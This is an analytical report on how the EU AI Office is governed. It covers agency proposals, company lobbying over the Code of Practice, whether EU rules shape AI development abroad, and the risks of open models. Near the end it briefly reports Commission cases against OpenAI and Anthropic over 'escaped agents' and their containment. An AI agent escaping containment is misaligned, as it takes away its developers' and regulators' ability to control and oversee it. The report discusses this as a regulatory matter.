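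Bruegel's main objection to a separate agency for the AI Act is that the rules keep changing. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained nothing on GPAI models, and legislators added those provisions in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2025, before all of the Act applied, the Commission proposed amending it. The AI Office helps to draft such amendments, and Bruegel fears that the drafting would get worse if the people who understand the technology moved to a separate agency. That fear seems reasonable, given how few such people the Commission has hired.

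The law is less of an obstacle. In the Meroni judgment of 1958, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission may give outside bodies only clearly defined executive powers, not wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court relaxed this limit in 2014, in a case about the power of the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to restrict short selling. An agency may now exercise some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and courts can review the result. The EU relied on this in 2024 when it created AMLA, an anti-money-laundering authority that will supervise 40 financial groups directly and can fine them.

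Bruegel thinks an agency for the DMA would be the most exposed to a Meroni challenge, because the DMA's enforcement powers resemble the competition powers that the EU Treaty gives to the Commission itself. It sees less risk for an agency enforcing the AI Act, which it describes as mainly a product regulation. On that view, the regulator has little discretion because it mostly checks whether companies meet set requirements, such as keeping a model's documentation up to date.

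This is convincing for the lower tier of GPAI models but less so for systemic-risk models. Bruegel concedes in an endnote that the duty to reduce systemic risk is broader and may involve some discretion. Deciding whether a company has done enough to stop its model from helping hackers means judging how much risk society should accept, and such judgements are the AI Safety Unit's main job. An agency could probably still make them, but the Act would first need firmer criteria.

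### Plans for a new agency

Zenner and Koomen want to move sooner, by turning the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. The new agency would investigate and fine GPAI providers and large platforms. The Commission would still decide which models count as systemic-risk models, which is meant to satisfy Meroni by keeping the most political decisions out of the agency. The agency would have 450 to 500 staff, about 140 of them for GPAI models and data processing. Fees from the companies would cover part of the cost. The AI Act currently charges GPAI providers no fees.

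Zenner runs the parliamentary office of Axel Voss, who has long called for a larger AI Office, though Zenner writes in a personal capacity. Koomen is an independent analyst of technology and democracy.

They answer Bruegel's objection about timing by noting that the Act's relevant provisions will already be two years old when the new budget begins. But the rules may still be changing then, since the Digital Omnibus amended the Act only in July 2026 and the Commission plans a wider review of its digital laws in early 2027. The plan also does not fully solve the problem of lost expertise. Policy staff would stay in the Commission while enforcement staff left, so both places would need people who understand the models.

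The plan is also harder to carry out than its summary suggests. The summary reads "No new EU agency, no standalone legislative proposal", but an executive agency cannot legally enforce rules against companies, so the detailed version requires a founding law for the converted agency and amendments to at least five existing laws. Bruegel estimates that a DSA agency would take three to four years to set up. At that pace, a body founded in 2028 would not be fully operational until about 2031.

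CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, has proposed a European Digital Agency to oversee digital rules across the EU, with national digital regulators carrying out its decisions and supervising smaller firms (de Streel and Meyers, 2025, *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*). Zenner and Koomen say the agency could take over GPAI enforcement from the Commission. As a more modest step, de Streel and Meyers suggest separate teams within the Commission for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. Alexandre de Streel is CERRE's academic director and a law professor at the University of Namur, and Zach Meyers is its director of research.

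CERRE's members include companies that such an agency would supervise. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the Irish and Greek telecoms regulators were among the members that gave the project support or input. CERRE says they are not responsible for the contents. The same four companies supported *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli, 2026), the later CERRE book that Zenner and Koomen cite for the proposal.

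American companies have a legitimate reason to want a less political regulator, since it would protect them from protectionist enforcement as well as shielding the EU from pressure from Washington. But an independent agency would not necessarily be strict. De Streel and Meyers also want "risk-tolerant" regulation of AI and more emphasis on innovation. The three proposals also come from a small circle of people. Zenner and Koomen thank Mario Mariniello, who wrote the Bruegel papers, and Meyers for discussing their plan with them.

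Novelli and colleagues prefer a hybrid, in which a Commission department works closely with one or more agencies that it does not run day to day. They also think the AI Office might need more autonomy if it ends up enforcing several laws.

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a dedicated agency. De Streel and Meyers warn that an institution evaluating its own legislation may be biased. The same concern applies to this review, because the Commission will be judging whether it should lose its own powers.

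### Influence from the companies

A new agency would not by itself stop companies from influencing the rules. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published the most detailed complaint about such influence, *Coded for Privileged Access*, in April 2025. It investigated the Code of Practice and found that the AI Office had invited model providers to their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said the organisations never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

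The groups also obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, since the chairs may have had their own reasons. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Jimmy Farrell saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the Office to include civil society. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied that tech companies had more access than others.

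Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, made a similar accusation, writing that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text in the final weeks of drafting. They believed the Commission had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so each company could use its signature to bargain for weaker rules. They argued that the Commission could also have adopted the Code without the companies' signatures, so it had less need to bargain than it seemed to think. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss, although the article gives no documents to support it.

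In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl raised a narrower point with the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Office had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS.

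Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic. Insiders said the contractors mainly organised meetings and summarised written comments. Even this work gives them some influence, because a summary can leave things out. As of early December 2026, no outcome of the complaint appears to be public.

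The Ombudsman has looked into other complaints about the Commission's work on AI. One inquiry concerned GPAI models' energy use and did not address the consultants. It was closed in October, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Another concerns the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, to which four civil society organisations objected. The Commission said Snabe would suspend several board roles, including one at Google Cloud, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026). In Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, a campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory objects that Snabe also owns AI shares worth millions of euros.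 Snabe does not work for the AI Office, so the case mainly raises doubts about the standards of the Commission, which the Office is part of.

The rules for the Scientific Panel are stricter. Article 68 of the Act requires its experts to be independent of AI providers, to take no instructions from anyone and to publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office has to manage any conflicts of interest. The Panel's members have clearer protection from political instructions than the officials they advise, although the Commission chooses them.

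The Advisory Forum is supposed to give companies, civil society and academics a formal role. Applications closed in September 2025. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five researchers wrote to the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, complaining that they still had no list of members or date for a first meeting. They argued that without the Forum, influence depended on contacts and experience in Brussels, which many smaller groups lack.

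Novelli and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the Forum, calling it essentially "an institutionalised form of lobbying". But the delay in appointing it probably hurt civil society more than the companies, which already had other ways to reach the Office. By the time the Commission appointed the Forum in June 2026, the Code of Practice and the guidelines for GPAI models had been in use for almost a year, and the Digital Omnibus was weeks from taking effect.

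## Whether EU rules shape AI development outside Europe

Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models, so the AI Office mainly supervises work that happens outside Europe. The Office could affect the whole industry if those companies apply the EU's rules everywhere, but it will have little influence on how they develop models if they follow the rules only for European customers.

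The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU can export its standards without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. In the de facto version, companies that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe also follow them elsewhere, because one standard is cheaper than several. In the de jure version, other governments pass similar laws.

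### Could a company treat Europe differently?

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gives five conditions for the de facto effect: a large consumer market, capable regulators, strict rules, targets that cannot escape the regulator by moving, and products that companies cannot profitably split into different versions.

The EU easily meets the condition on market size, with about 450 million consumers. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also credited it with regulatory capacity, because it had hired AI experts and built up decades of experience with product safety law. That assessment now looks generous, given the AI Office's slow recruitment and its lack of access to Claude Mythos Preview.

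The EU's rules for systemic-risk models are strict by international standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, finds that the EU covers more models, risks and types of harm than any US state law. But Illinois will be stricter on audits. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, so a company that satisfies the AI Office may still have more to do in Illinois.

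The Act applies to anyone who sells to European consumers, and those consumers cannot move to escape EU law. Almada and Radu point out that providers also have little control over whether their models fall into the stricter class, because that depends on a fixed threshold or a Commission decision.

The hardest condition to judge is whether companies can split their products by market. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, but a company may not need one. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, summarise Joel Christoph's argument that AI differs from data protection in this way. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI company, Christoph argues, can sell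 the same model everywhere and write the extra risk assessments and disclosures only for Europe. They also cite Iradukunda's opposite view that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which makes the model too expensive to customise for each market.

Each argument is right about some of the duties. A company cannot protect the same model weights from theft to different standards in Europe and America, and once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, it has the results wherever it operates. But it can easily send a report only to the AI Office. Safeguards may or may not extend beyond Europe, because a developer can either train the model to refuse dangerous requests from anyone or run filters on its servers only for European users. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for security and testing, and weakest for disclosure.

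A company can also withhold a model from Europe. Ieva Ilves, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that Anthropic may have kept Mythos outside the Act by limiting it to a closed research preview. She calls this decision rational, though she also blames Europe's lack of expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies. The legal benefit is uncertain because even internal use can count as placing a model on the market under the Commission's guidelines.

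Companies also lose sales by staying out of Europe, so they are unlikely to do so for long. But they may stay out while a model is new and its dangers are least understood, which is when the AI Office would most want to examine it. Ilves proposes a confidential testing route under the Act for models with strategic cyber capabilities.

### What researchers predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), writing in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* before ChatGPT appeared and before the Act contained any GPAI rules, thought both de facto and de jure Brussels effects were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect mainly from large American companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. Making a non-compliant version of such a product can require early design changes and the maintenance of two sets of technology.

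They were less sure about foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls GPAI models, which they wrote "may also experience a de facto effect". Developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. The main forecast is still untested because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

Almada and Radu expected a more limited effect because of how the EU designed the Act. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and it based the Act largely on its power over the single market. The result is a product safety law, which suits risks that a company can measure as probability times severity better than it suits fundamental rights. Countries that want to protect those rights directly will add their own requirements, so complying with the Act will not be enough there. Countries that copy the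 Act will also adopt its weaknesses. Almada (2025) again predicted a limited reach in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*.

This criticism applies less to systemic-risk models. Whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers is closer to an ordinary safety question than whether it respects human dignity. Almada and Radu themselves thought a Brussels effect was more likely for the rules on these models than for most of the Act.

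### Who signed, and what changed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. An earlier Commission list had 28 names, but the eight no longer listed were not leading model developers. No major Chinese developer is on either list.

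Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk. Critics can cite this as a partial refusal, and xAI must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal to sign is more significant because it shows that a large developer can reject the Code and still sell in Europe, although Meta remains bound by the Act.

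Signing the Code is also weak evidence of support. Google signed it while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, according to News From The States' *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard*.

Risto Uuk told Transformer in autumn 2025 that frontier developers had expressed interest in using the Code as a regulatory baseline worldwide. This is plausible, because a company facing many different laws would save money if those laws all followed one model. But Uuk did not name the developers, and their interest does not commit them to applying the Code worldwide.

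Companies' published safety frameworks, which describe how they test for and manage severe risks, would be better evidence. Many resemble the Code, but companies were writing them before it existed. By 2024, twenty companies had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge. The Oxford study *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared the third draft of the Code with the public documents of more than a dozen companies and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. Because that draft came before any company had signed the Code, the similarity suggests that the Code drew on industry practice.

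CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless says the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both assessments can be true if most of the measures were already in use at some company but few companies followed them all. The Code would then matter most for the companies with the weakest practices. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

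The Code is also a poor explanation for why companies publish their frameworks. It requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the European, Californian and South Korean laws would affect risk management.

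### Copying or parallel development

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the obvious candidates for American copies of the EU rules. Both states passed their laws in 2025. METR (2026) compares them with the Code:

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
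| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, with exceptions | 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Given to the AI Office | Published | Published, in more detail |
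| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The clearest copying is between New York and California. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the text of New York's RAISE Act as nearly identical to that of California's SB 53. The link to Europe is weaker. Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, sees California as following the EU's lead but finds few similarities between the laws. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no direct EU counterpart to SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". If California's legislators had copied the EU rules, they would probably have kept more of the definitions.

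CSIS favors coevolution as the explanation for the similarities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the computing threshold that most state bills use, and the EU's negotiators also used it as a benchmark. Many people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier Californian bill before chairing a working group on the Code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and an influential report for California's governor.

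The CSIS analysis's conclusion is more persuasive because Laura Caroli, who contributed to it, helped draft the AI Act and might have been expected to give the EU more credit. But if ideas moved in both directions, nobody can say exactly how much of SB 53 would exist without the EU.

The influence of EU rules is easier to test in other countries. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that matter for AI but have no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. Evaluation is the central duty in Article 55, so the article has so far had almost no de jure effect in these countries. This could change, as Kenya and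 Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* quotes the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who says the AI Act is too complicated to copy because it combines product safety checks, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the Act's influence is better described as "experimentalist governance", in which governments try their own approaches and learn from one another.

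American politics makes imitation even harder. The think tank interface noted in July 2025 that the US government's AI testing body, CAISI, has an explicit mission to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The federal government also opposes many state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but its June order only set up a voluntary scheme. These policies and the tariff threats make it politically risky for an American company to present EU rules as its global standard, even if it follows them in practice.

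### Models that anyone can download

The Brussels effect works through companies that want to keep selling in Europe. CEPS argued in June 2026 that this gives the EU little control over open models. The Act applies in full to an open model with systemic risk, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. But these rules bind the provider, and people can keep copying the model's weights whatever happens to the company. DeepSeek's files, for example, remained available despite investigations in 13 jurisdictions.

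CEPS describes three possible futures. In the worst, an open model as capable as Mythos appears within 18 months, before regulators are ready, and attackers with much less skill can carry out serious cyberattacks. In the middle one, open developers gradually adopt safer release practices to protect their reputations and market access, and the EU uses its trade leverage to shape those practices, producing a Brussels effect. In the best, other companies follow Anthropic in giving dangerous capabilities to defenders first, and defenders prepare before open models catch up.

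The timing in CEPS's scenarios is hard to reconcile. CEPS expects open models to lag by six months, so an open equivalent of Mythos would arrive by about October 2026, much sooner than the 18 months in its pessimistic case.

CEPS's main proposal is to give legal duties to the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. These companies have more to lose in Europe than an anonymous person sharing a file, and removing a model from them would make it harder for ordinary users to find. But CEPS acknowledges that files also spread through mirror sites and torrents, which determined attackers would use. The platforms would also need someone to tell them which models are dangerous, so the proposal depends on the AI Office having the in-house testing capacity that CEPS wants. CEPS says the solution is not a new law, but the new duties would probably require one, since CEPS describes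 Hugging Face as having no regulatory mandate.

### Influence through enforcement

In May 2026, Christoph argued that the Office's first months of enforcement would help decide whether regulators elsewhere took the EU's approach seriously. If enforcement produced useful safety information in a reusable form, those regulators could build on it. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) had earlier recommended a standard summary for evaluations, stating which version of a model the testers examined, what access they had and which methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether to rely on the results or repeat the tests. A standard summary would also weaken Christoph's own objection about divisibility, since companies would have a reason to use their European paperwork elsewhere.

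Since August the Office has shown that it will use its powers, but it has produced little that foreign regulators can use. The Commission has not published the replies to its information requests, and by 6 December it had not decided any case under the GPAI rules.

The cases the Commission is considering against OpenAI and Anthropic over their escaped agents could have more influence abroad than most. A company cannot easily apply one containment standard in Europe and another elsewhere, so a decision requiring stronger containment would probably change how it tests models everywhere. The Commission would have to win the argument that the AI Act covers testing.

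*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the EU was also considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. Bradford's theory predicts that the EU will be more likely to seek treaties where its own capacity to regulate is limited.
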